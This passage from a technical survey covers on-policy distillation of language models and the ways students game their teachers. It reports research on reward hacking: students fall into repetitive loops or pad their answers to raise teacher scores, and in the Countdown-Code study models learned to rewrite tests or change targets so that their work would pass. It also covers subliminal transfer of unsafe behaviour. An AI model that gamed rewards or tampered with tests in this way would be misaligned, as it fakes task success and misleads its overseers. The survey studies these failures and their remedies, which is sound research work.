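The two models should also split text into tokens the same way. Fu and colleagues describe a student that writes the opening reasoning tag `<think>` as three tokens, `<`, `think` and `>`, while the teacher's tokenizer splits the same characters after `th`. The teacher then gives the lone `<` a low probability, and training penalises the student for text that is identical to the teacher's.

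Fu and colleagues trace the method to two ICLR 2024 papers. Agarwal and colleagues set out a general framework for distilling on a student's own text, and Gu and colleagues derived a practical way to minimise the divergence above. Gu and colleagues already reported outputs that had degraded into repetition. Thinking Machines Lab described the per-token version in 2025. The developers of several large open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have used on-policy distillation or close variants. The experiments below use much smaller students, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

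### Better odds on problems within reach

On-policy distillation can bring a student close to its teacher's accuracy. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher. On the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, compared with the teacher's 39.3%. The teacher was a copy of the student after reinforcement learning, so the two probably already wrote in similar ways.

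The gain came from solving the same problems more often. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per problem before and after training, and the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the untrained student could solve. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve, whether it was trained with this teacher or with another, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview.

Their search favoured that conclusion because they gave the untrained student 768 more attempts at problems that only the trained one had solved, but never did the reverse. Still, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The trained version's lead over the untrained one was clear at up to 64 attempts per problem and narrowed as the number approached 1,024.

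The advantage formula helps explain this limit because it scores only tokens that the student writes. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined positions where the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top 16. The student's median probability for the teacher's token was about 0.0002. At 95.5% of these positions, the chance of sampling that token at least once in four tries was below 1%. A teacher that only scores the student's text can't show the student a step it would never have written, as a stored solution can.

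### A student that learned to repeat itself

Cui and colleagues also reproduced a known failure, with Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table compares it with the successful run.

| Model | Accuracy | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
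| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student's accuracy rose 5.2 points, but nearly all its answers ran to the 8,192-token limit. Accuracy could presumably still rise because a response can count as correct if the student states the answer before it starts to ramble.

Besides the teacher, the runs had different students, training problems and length limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. The first student had already learned to write long solutions, and the second was a base model.

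The loss settled as smoothly in the bad run as in the good one, and the student came to favour the responses that the teacher scored highly, which rules out a simple failure of optimisation. The problem was that the teacher scored poor responses highly. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained students' responses by average advantage. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, responses with higher advantages were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. One response in the top tenth consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times.

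This ranking needs no training, so a developer could use it to reject a teacher before starting a full run. Checking the teacher's own answers would not have exposed the problem, since Qwen3-4B showed no severe repetition in them.

### How repetition produces agreement

Language models, including the teacher, give high probability to text that has just been repeated. Yu and colleagues extracted the repeated passages from repetitive rollouts and built prompts that contained them different numbers of times. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. In one rollout, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over until the two models' top predictions always agreed.

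The average advantage can't exceed 0. A student can approach 0 by reasoning as the teacher does, or by writing text that any language model would continue the same way, such as a phrase repeated in a loop. If the student gives the next word of the loop a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the advantage is about −0.01. A real attempt at a hard step could easily have an advantage of −1.

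Yu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher, Qwen3-8B, would break out of a loop. They cut off repetitive responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher continue them. It continued the loop in 93% of cases. It always chose the most probable token, which tends to favour loops, so random sampling might have given a lower figure. During training, the share of the student's rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

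They call this student-induced teacher hacking, a form of the teacher hacking that can also occur with fixed data. It isn't obvious how the student learns to do it, because in the usual version of the method, each token's update depends only on that token's advantage. The student therefore gets no credit for starting a loop that makes later tokens easy to predict.

Fu and colleagues' examples suggest one way a student can end up in a loop. After their student had effectively reached an answer, the teacher still gave high probability to words such as "wait" and to further checking, when it should have favoured stopping. Training would make the student more likely to continue. The longer it continues, the more chances it has to fall into a loop, and the teacher's scores do little to discourage a loop once it has started.

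Crediting each token with the advantages of later tokens would follow the full objective more faithfully, but the updates would be much noisier. Fu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on update variance that grows with the fourth power of sequence length, compared with the square for the usual version. In a toy task where a small network had to move along a line to a target, the noisier method often left it drifting to the wrong place.

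### Very long and very short answers

Wang and colleagues explain the length problems through the average advantage per token,

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens with an average advantage of −0.5. If the student adds 4,500 tokens of filler at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.06. The sum falls from −250 to −295, so padding pays only when training averages over the length of the answer.

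Stopping early can also raise the average score. The opening words of a solution often score well, so a student that writes "We are given the problem" and then stops can have a positive average without attempting any mathematics.

Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B wrote longer and longer answers when its teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way, ended up writing extremely short answers. In each run, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

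The padding explanation depends on how the program combines tokens. If it averages within each rollout first, as Cui and colleagues' program did, each token in a long rollout counts for less, so padding a bad solution does weaken the penalty on its tokens. Yu and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens in a batch, which removes this effect. Their student's answers still grew to 22,395 tokens on average, so the averaging method can't be the only cause of long answers.

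### Wrong solutions that the teacher prefers

Repetition is an extreme case of the teacher scoring bad work above good work. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with ordinary solutions. They sampled 16 attempts per question from a student and compared correct and wrong attempts at the same question. The teacher "prefers" the wrong attempt if the sum of $\log \pi_S - \log \pi_T$ over its tokens is lower than the correct attempt's sum, so training would penalise it less in total. The table shows how often that happened on two levels of mathematics problems and three tests of knowledge.

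| Student and teacher | Maths, level 4 | Maths, level 5 | CSQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4B and 12B | 22.8% | 27.0% | 39.2% | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3, 4B and 27B | 21.7% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 36.3% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 35.5% | 38.6% | 33.6% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | 34.7% | 37.9% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 65.6% |

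The teachers do better than the 50% expected from chance on mathematics, but all three Qwen3 teachers do worse than chance on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. A teacher four times as large barely helps, and it does even worse on SuperGPQA.

The sum includes the student's own probabilities, so these figures don't exactly measure how often the teacher assigns a higher probability to a wrong solution than to a correct one. A solution twice as long with the same disagreement per token also has twice the total, so a short wrong answer can score better than a long correct one.

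Wang and colleagues corrected for length by taking the average advantage per token in correct rollouts and subtracting the average in wrong ones. They compared four teachers, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. For the strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this difference stayed negative, so the teacher tended to score wrong answers above correct ones. Its student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. The best results came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, for which the difference began negative but later rose above zero.

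That failure may depend on details of the run. In Wang and colleagues' main results, the same student scores 13.5% on AIME 2025 after training with the same strong teacher and the same kind of clipping. When they replaced the base model with the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger teacher gave slightly better results than the weaker one.

### Filtering rollouts and limiting extreme scores

The simplest remedy is to leave the worst responses out of training. Cui and colleagues excluded every response that reached the length limit. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, average accuracy on AMC 2023 and three years of AIME rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the responses contributed to training. The gain was 2.6 percentage points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and only 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

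Starting with SFT worked better. A student first trained on written solutions reached 16.4% and never began to repeat itself. It also started from a higher level, so some of its lead did not come from avoiding the collapse.

Other fixes limit how much a single token can matter. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the gradient. Wang and colleagues tried cutting off advantages beyond a fixed range, and also compressing them with

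$$\tilde a_t = \text{sign}(a_t)\,\log(1 + |a_t|)$$

which turns the −3.91 for "13" into −1.59 and leaves small advantages almost unchanged.

They report that these changes remove the length problem, but the effect on accuracy was modest. With the weaker teacher, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 28.1 on seven tests without a limit, 28.6 with the cut-off and 30.4 with compression. With the stronger teacher, it averaged 26.7, 28.1 and 26.8, respectively. Training the same student with GRPO on outcome rewards gave 22.4, so distillation helped this weak student considerably even without the changes.

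For the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage over outcome rewards shrinks to about one point. With the stronger teacher and the cut-off, the student averaged 34.4 on the three years of AIME and a fourth competition, while GRPO without a teacher averaged 33.4. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their student beat others trained with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, but on the published scores GRPO alone beat them too.

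### Comparing more than the sampled token

Fu and colleagues compare the teacher and student on the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student wrote. They rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to 1 and minimise the KL divergence between them. They also stop the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, because these tokens can lead it into text where the teacher's scores are less reliable.

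With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 28.2 to 36.4. The new method reached 41.7. A simpler fix achieved most of the same improvement: ignoring the tokens that the two models split differently raised the ordinary method's score to 40.7. Much of the fix's gain came from AIME 2024, where the student solved five more of the 30 questions.

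When training alternated between mathematics and household tasks, the new method raised the mathematics average from 34.8 to 41.7, which is the 19.8% gain reported in the abstract. This result is sensitive to small changes in the method. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's list gave the best average, 42.9, when the student trained on mathematics alone. In the mixed training, the same change gave an average of only 26.9, below that of the untrained model.

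Rescaling can understate the student's error. In the earlier example, suppose $K$ is 2 and the teacher's top tokens after "x =" are "12" at 0.9 and "36" at 0.05. The student gives these tokens 0.3 and 0.1, and gives the wrong number, "13", a probability of 0.5. After rescaling, the student has 0.75 and 0.25 and the teacher has 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is only 0.21 because it excludes the probability the student gave to "13".

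Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE, leaves the student's probabilities as they are. It measures the gap as

$$d_t = \sum_{v \in K_t} \bar\pi_T(v) \log \frac{\bar\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

where $K_t$ is the teacher's list and $\bar\pi_T$ the rescaled teacher. In the example, $d_t$ is 1.06, and 0.92 of that comes from the probability the student put outside the list. At the 20% of positions with the largest gaps, TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student can learn tokens it would never have sampled.

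TIDE also penalises the 20% of sampled tokens that the student most overrates. For these tokens it replaces $a_t$ with $2(e^{a_t/2} - 1)$, which can't go below −2. Positions that neither rule selects have no effect on training, so a loop on which both models agree is no longer treated as useful guidance.

The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, averaged over nine mathematics tests. The teacher itself scored 36.6%.

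| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,465 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 |
| Most overrated tokens only | 14.6% | 29,655 |
| The same, with the limited penalty | 18.6% | about 23,600 |
| Teacher's tokens only | 18.3% | about 13,900 |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 16.3% | 5,261 |

Limiting the penalty improved accuracy but left the answers very long. Training on the teacher's tokens without that limit cut the length by more than a third compared with ordinary distillation, and combining the two cut it by two-thirds. When the student and teacher were already similar, as with JustRL-1.5B, TIDE scored 46.7% and ordinary distillation 45.7%, so TIDE's changes help mainly when the two models differ.

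### Retraining the teacher

Zhan and colleagues instead trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to solve tasks while staying close to a small model's way of writing. After this training, the rate at which Qwen3-8B preferred wrong attempts fell from 47.6% to 36.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.3% to 31.6% on the easier mathematics problems.

Its student, Qwen3-1.7B, then scored 61.5% on those mathematics problems. On-policy distillation from the original teacher had given 50.2%, below the untrained student's 52.6%. The retrained teacher was only about 4 points better at the task than the original, which can't easily explain the student's 11-point improvement. The Gemma student improved less, by 2.8 points.

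They also reversed the goal and rewarded the teacher for diverging from the small model, to give developers a way to stop others from copying their models. The resulting Qwen3-8B teacher still solved 65.1% of the easier mathematics problems, slightly more than the original, but its student's score fell to 21.5%. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether a student can learn from it.

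The teacher's preference for wrong attempts doesn't fully explain this collapse. On MMLU-Pro, that preference was nearly the same for the sabotaged teacher (47.2%) and the original (47.6%), yet the student's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 12.3%.

### ToolOPD: checking the teacher against the outcome

None of these fixes shows the teacher whether the student's attempt succeeded. *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that information for agents that use tools. After each attempt, the teacher receives the whole trajectory and its outcome and writes a one-line rule. When an agent put a clean cup in a microwave after many pointless inspections, the teacher wrote, "Verify and clean objects before placing them in appliances."

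The teacher then scores the student's actions twice, with and without the rule in its prompt. If $\Delta$ is the change in a token's log-probability, the token's credit is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 2\sigma(\beta d \Delta) - 1\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $d$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. With $\beta$ at 5, suppose the rule raises the probability of "clean" from 0.2 to 0.4. In a successful attempt, the token gets a credit of 0.94. In a failed one, it gets 0, because the teacher's advice points towards something that didn't work. An inspection whose probability the rule doesn't change also gets 0.

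The average credit over an action's tokens sets how strongly training pulls that action towards the teacher's probabilities. This pull doesn't apply to the student's reasoning, and GRPO trains on the outcome at the same time. The check relies on the teacher's diagnosis being correct, because a rule against the wrong action in a failed attempt still earns credit if it makes that action less likely.

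Zhao and colleagues used a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives success rates on household and shopping tasks, and accuracy on search questions.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.4 | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Untrained student | 0.8 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 29.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| GRPO | 17.5 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| ToolOPD | 56.9 | 58.6 | 32.4 |

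Distillation alone made the student worse on two of the three tasks. ToolOPD outperformed the teacher on ALFWorld and WebShop, which shows that a student can surpass its teacher if it also learns from outcomes. On search questions, it scored below the teacher and less than a point above GRPO.

Most of the improvement comes from adding distillation to GRPO, not from the rules. In the ablation on ALFWorld, GRPO alone succeeded 14.8% of the time. Adding ordinary distillation on actions raised this to 53.9%, also putting rules in the teacher's prompt raised it to 54.7%, and full ToolOPD reached 59.4%. (These figures differ slightly from those above, which give each type of task equal weight.) The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 episodes, in which case full ToolOPD would have solved 76 and ordinary distillation 69. That difference of seven episodes could be chance, but the gain from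 adding any distillation to GRPO is far too large for that.

On three further tests of tool use, the 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 16.8 with ToolOPD, 13.2 with GRPO and 13.1 with ToolRL's reward for matching reference calls. Even with ToolOPD, it scored only 3.3% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Writing the rules and scoring each action twice takes time, and ToolOPD took about four times as long as GRPO to process the same number of training tokens. But the student learned more from each token with ToolOPD, and reached a given score on the training benchmark in 18.2 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 19.5 it needed with GRPO.

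## Teacher hacking and other ways of gaming a fixed reference

A live teacher scores whatever the student writes, though its scores can be misleading, as with repetitive loops. A stored reference trajectory stays the same throughout training, and training hard for similarity to it can fail in three ways. The student can copy the form of the teacher's work without the substance, exploit a weakness in the similarity measure, or match the reference faithfully and pick up the teacher's faults. These failures need different remedies. If the reference is faulty, for example, a better similarity measure would only make the student copy the faults more exactly.

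### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

Developers can measure how close a student is to its teacher, but usually not how close it is to ideal behaviour. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) made both measurable by treating the behaviour of a third model, a 3-billion-parameter oracle, as the ideal. In the main experiment, they trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on the oracle's responses to 25,000 summarisation prompts, so both began as imperfect copies of it. The student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 200,000 prompts, for 50 passes through the data.

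Throughout training, they measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out prompts. Teacher hacking occurs when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

For example, suppose the next word is either "rose" or "fell". The oracle gives "rose" a probability of 0.7, and the teacher gives it 0.9. The student starts at 0.5 and moves towards the teacher. The distances below are KL divergences.

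| Student's probability for "rose" | Distance from teacher | Distance from oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 |

The student passes through the right answer on its way to the teacher's, and ends up further from the oracle than it started.

When Tiapkin and colleagues stored one teacher response per prompt and reused it on every pass, the student's distance from the oracle again fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the student kept improving on held-out prompts by its own training measure.

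The pattern did not appear when either the teacher or the student generated new responses for each pass, and both distances kept falling. Training for only one to three passes on the fixed data also avoided the harm.

The damage seems to come from training repeatedly on one limited sample of the teacher's responses. If moving towards an imperfect teacher were harmful in itself, fresh responses from the same teacher should have done harm too. This suggests that the "rose" example is not the whole explanation.

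Experiments on data diversity support the same conclusion. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of stored responses constant but used a half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five responses to each. The training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle, which a developer watching only the usual curves would have missed. Keeping all the prompts and storing two or three responses to each brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with fresh student responses stopped the distance from the oracle from rising, and replacing half removed the problem.

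There were some exceptions. On a translation task, less diverse prompts made almost no difference. When a 77-million-parameter student was trained with the largest teacher, its distance from the teacher also rose slightly, so Tiapkin and colleagues classed that run as overfitting.

They also propose a warning sign that needs no oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law, which is a straight line when distance and training time are both plotted on logarithmic scales. With fixed data, the curve departed from this line when teacher hacking set in. A developer could watch for this change, but ordinary overfitting would presumably cause it too, so it is a reason to stop and test the student on the real task rather than proof of teacher hacking.

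### What carries over to an alignment reward

Tiapkin and colleagues trained with distillation losses, which use the teacher's probability for every possible next token. An alignment reward gives one number for a whole rollout or step, so it can't make the student copy the teacher nearly as precisely. Their models were also small and of an older design. The number of safe passes is therefore unlikely to carry over, but task performance still needs to be measured separately from similarity to the teacher. In MENTOR, too, a larger alignment weight brought the student slightly closer to the teacher and lowered all three task scores.

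It is less clear whether GRPO's fresh rollouts offer protection. In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment, when the student generated its own responses, the teacher supplied new probabilities for each one. With an alignment reward, the rollouts are new on every pass, but the reference stays the same. Tiapkin and colleagues did not test this case, which falls between their fixed and fresh conditions. Choosing a checkpoint by its results on held-out questions, as Deng and colleagues did for SRL, is a sensible precaution.

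Even fresh teacher scores don't always prevent the student from losing what it has learned. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed agents through on-policy distillation and grouped their tasks by how often the teacher solved them. On tasks the teacher never solved, a Qwen student's success rate fell 27.4 points from its peak, and a Gemma student's fell 22.1 points. Success rates stayed near their peak on tasks the teacher always solved. The students had learned to do things the teacher couldn't, and further training towards the teacher undid much of that progress.

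Other results suggest that a teacher's mistakes matter less. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), students with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters gained about as much from problems the teacher got wrong as from problems it got right. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) found that students improved at about the same rate whether or not their trajectories contained noisy teacher scores. These results may be compatible with the agents' losses, because a teacher can give useful guidance on how to reason even if its final answer is wrong, and an overall average can hide losses on the tasks where the teacher is least reliable.

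### Copying the form of good work

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of form without substance in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student to fix bugs, using 22,000 examples with fixes by human programmers. In one version, the only reward came from a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the human fixes from the student's. Fixes that looked more human received a higher reward.

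The student learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy did not improve. Damani and colleagues explain that the demonstrations clearly show the size of an edit but only imply its correctness. When they multiplied the discriminator's score by a reward for passing the tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Training on the tests alone also produced accurate fixes, but the student tended to rewrite the whole program.

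The discriminator's input can also affect training stability. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the student's stories swung up and down during training. Training became more stable when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of the plot, style and tone.

Resemblance to the teacher can also be a poor guide to success in coding agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on Claude's trajectories by SFT. The student shared 0.204 of its teacher's tool-use patterns in attempts that passed and 0.193 in attempts that failed. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could raise success rates, but a difference of 0.011 is weak support.

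### More critiques, then the same critique repeated

A student can also exploit the way a program measures similarity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained student models to judge two answers by writing a critique and then picking the better one. An outcome reward for the right pick is noisy because the student can guess. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked the right answer.

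Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for agreement with a human critique of the same two answers. The human critique gives the student the same kind of target as a teacher model's reference. A separate language model lists the main points in the student's and the human's critiques and counts how many match. Recall is the share of the human's points that the student also made, and precision is the share of the student's points that match one of the human's. F1, as in MENTOR's F1 variant, is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of points in the two critiques.

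The critique reward first measured recall. The student learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but made it a worse judge. F1 then replaced recall, but after longer training the student began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Suppose the human critique makes two points: that answer A gets a date wrong, and that it ignores half the question.

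| Student's critique | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one of them right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten points, including both right ones | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Only the wrong date | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The wrong date twice, counted as one point | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The wrong date twice, each copy matched to a human point | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

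Recall never falls when the student adds a point, so the safest strategy is to list every possible complaint, just as it is to call every tool under MENTOR's recall variant. F1 removes that incentive because the eight irrelevant points lower precision. But F1 also rewards a student for making one safe point and leaving out less certain ones.

Repeating a point shouldn't raise F1 if the scoring model counts correctly, as the fourth row shows. Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward. The scoring model may have sometimes treated copies as separate points and matched them to different human points, as in the last row. Wang and colleagues also trained another model to predict the score for examples without a human critique, and that model could have overrated repetition too.

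They changed the scoring instructions so that the scoring model first checks whether the critique repeats a point several times and, if so, gives it 0 for recall, precision and F1. This removes the reward for repetition, but the student can still make a single safe point. The final student doesn't seem to have relied on a few stock phrases, though. Its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a student trained on outcomes alone.

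The critique reward also made the student a somewhat better judge. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without that reward. But the seven scores they list for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is probably 1.9 points, not 3.2.

Their early tests also show why a developer can't choose a similarity measure only by its accuracy on existing examples. On 49 critiques they labelled by hand, recall over all the points was the most accurate measure they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scoring model, it matched the labels on 46 critiques, compared with 42 for F1 over all the points. But those critiques came from models that had not trained against the measure, and once a student could earn reward by raising recall, high recall no longer indicated a good critique.

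### Cheating in the reference data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies what happens when the teacher cheats in a few of its trajectories. In each task, the student must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 64, it could write (3 + 5) × 8. The student can edit both its solution file and the file that contains the test, so it can also pass by rewriting the test to accept any answer, or by changing the target to 16 and writing 3 + 5 + 8.

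The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 trajectories that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. They fine-tuned several student models on this set and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, but most of the others did after it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. They had hardly cheated immediately after fine-tuning, so a check at that stage would have found nothing wrong. The fine-tuning examples had made cheating just likely enough for the models to try it during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for it.

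With 1% cheats in the training data, the student model Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But when Khalifa and colleagues raised the share to 5%, 10% or 20% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases. A 1% share is therefore enough for some models but not for all.

The examples may also have taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target or the numbers. The 7B model also cheated more on other work. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, a monitoring model flagged 38% of its passing solutions as cheating, up from 3%. The flagged solutions hard-coded the answers to tests that the 7B model could see.

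Filtering by outcome did not catch the cheats because the filter ran the test that the teacher had rewritten. Checking against the original problem did catch them. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat before SFT, the same 7-billion-parameter student hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

In mathematics, a filter can compare the teacher's answer with a known one that the teacher can't edit, which closes that loophole, but the filter still doesn't check how the teacher reached the answer. Azarbal's post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that training on outputs with perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to game its reward. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. *Designing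 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a related failure during reinforcement learning. A perfectly accurate filter removed every successful hack, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs because the filter kept correct solutions that had also overwritten the tests.

A student can inherit faults from its teacher that are not visible in the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's preferences or misaligned behaviour from unrelated text, provided that both models start from the same base parameters. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports this effect in agents, where students inherited a preference for an unsafe action from trajectories of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering.

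### Does rewarding a match pass on the same faults?

The closest test is another experiment by Damani and colleagues, on the Countdown tasks, in which 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and every method started from the same round of SFT on these demonstrations.

| Training after SFT | Cheating | Accuracy on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little | Little improvement |
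| Match with the demonstrations only | Little | Little improvement |
| Outcome reward only | Over 96% | Collapsed |
| Match multiplied by outcome reward | 1% | About 60%, up from 20% |

In this experiment, the match reward did not teach the model to cheat, and it kept cheating low even when the outcome reward encouraged it. But the faulty demonstrations may not be the main reason for the 96%, because in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments the same model learned to cheat on about 60% of problems without seeing any examples.

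The match reward also differs from most alignment rewards because the discriminator compares the student with the demonstrations as a group. If a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations and a share $\pi$ of the student's outputs have some feature, an ideal discriminator that considers only that feature gives those outputs a score of

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

If 10% of the demonstrations and half of the student's outputs are cheats, an ideal discriminator gives a cheat a score of 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, and an honest attempt 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64, so training discourages cheating. Once the student's share falls to 10%, both score 0.5 and training no longer discourages cheating. In theory, a student trained only to match its teacher would therefore cheat as often as the teacher does. Damani and colleagues' student cheated less than that, so a real discriminator evidently doesn't behave exactly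 like the ideal one.

If each task had its own reference, the reward would favour cheating only on tasks where the teacher cheated. On other tasks, an attempt that rewrites the test would match the honest reference poorly and lose reward, much as comparison with STAR's reference exposed the redundant airport lookup. With 1.2% of references faulty, the honest ones should outweigh them in training unless the student learns to recognise the tasks on which the teacher cheated. That may be possible, because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution, probably mostly on the harder problems.

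An alignment reward also reinforces only behavior that the student already shows at least occasionally. A student that never edits the test can't earn reward for doing so, whereas SFT trains it directly on the teacher's edit. An alignment reward by itself is therefore probably less likely than SFT to pass on a rare fault, though neither group tested this with a separate reference for each task.

The benefit of letting the student write its own text depends on how much information the teacher's scores contain. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), on-policy distillation passed on the teacher's hidden preference for a particular animal after only 5,024 student samples. Although the student wrote all the text, the teacher's probabilities carried the preference. A single similarity score contains far less information than those probabilities, so it should pass on less of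 the teacher's hidden traits.

Many students imitate the teacher directly before reinforcement learning starts, as in AutoTraj and STAR. They can learn faults from the teacher's data at that stage, before the alignment reward has any effect, and reinforcement learning can then amplify those faults.

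## Combining the teacher's score with the outcome reward

An outcome reward can stop a student from copying its teacher's faults, but only if it outweighs the teacher's score where the two disagree. Most methods add the two with fixed weights. A bonus for resembling the teacher can change which behaviour is best, unlike some added rewards that speed up learning without doing so.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

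In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simplified version in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1. By repeating these two moves forever, the agent can earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

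Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

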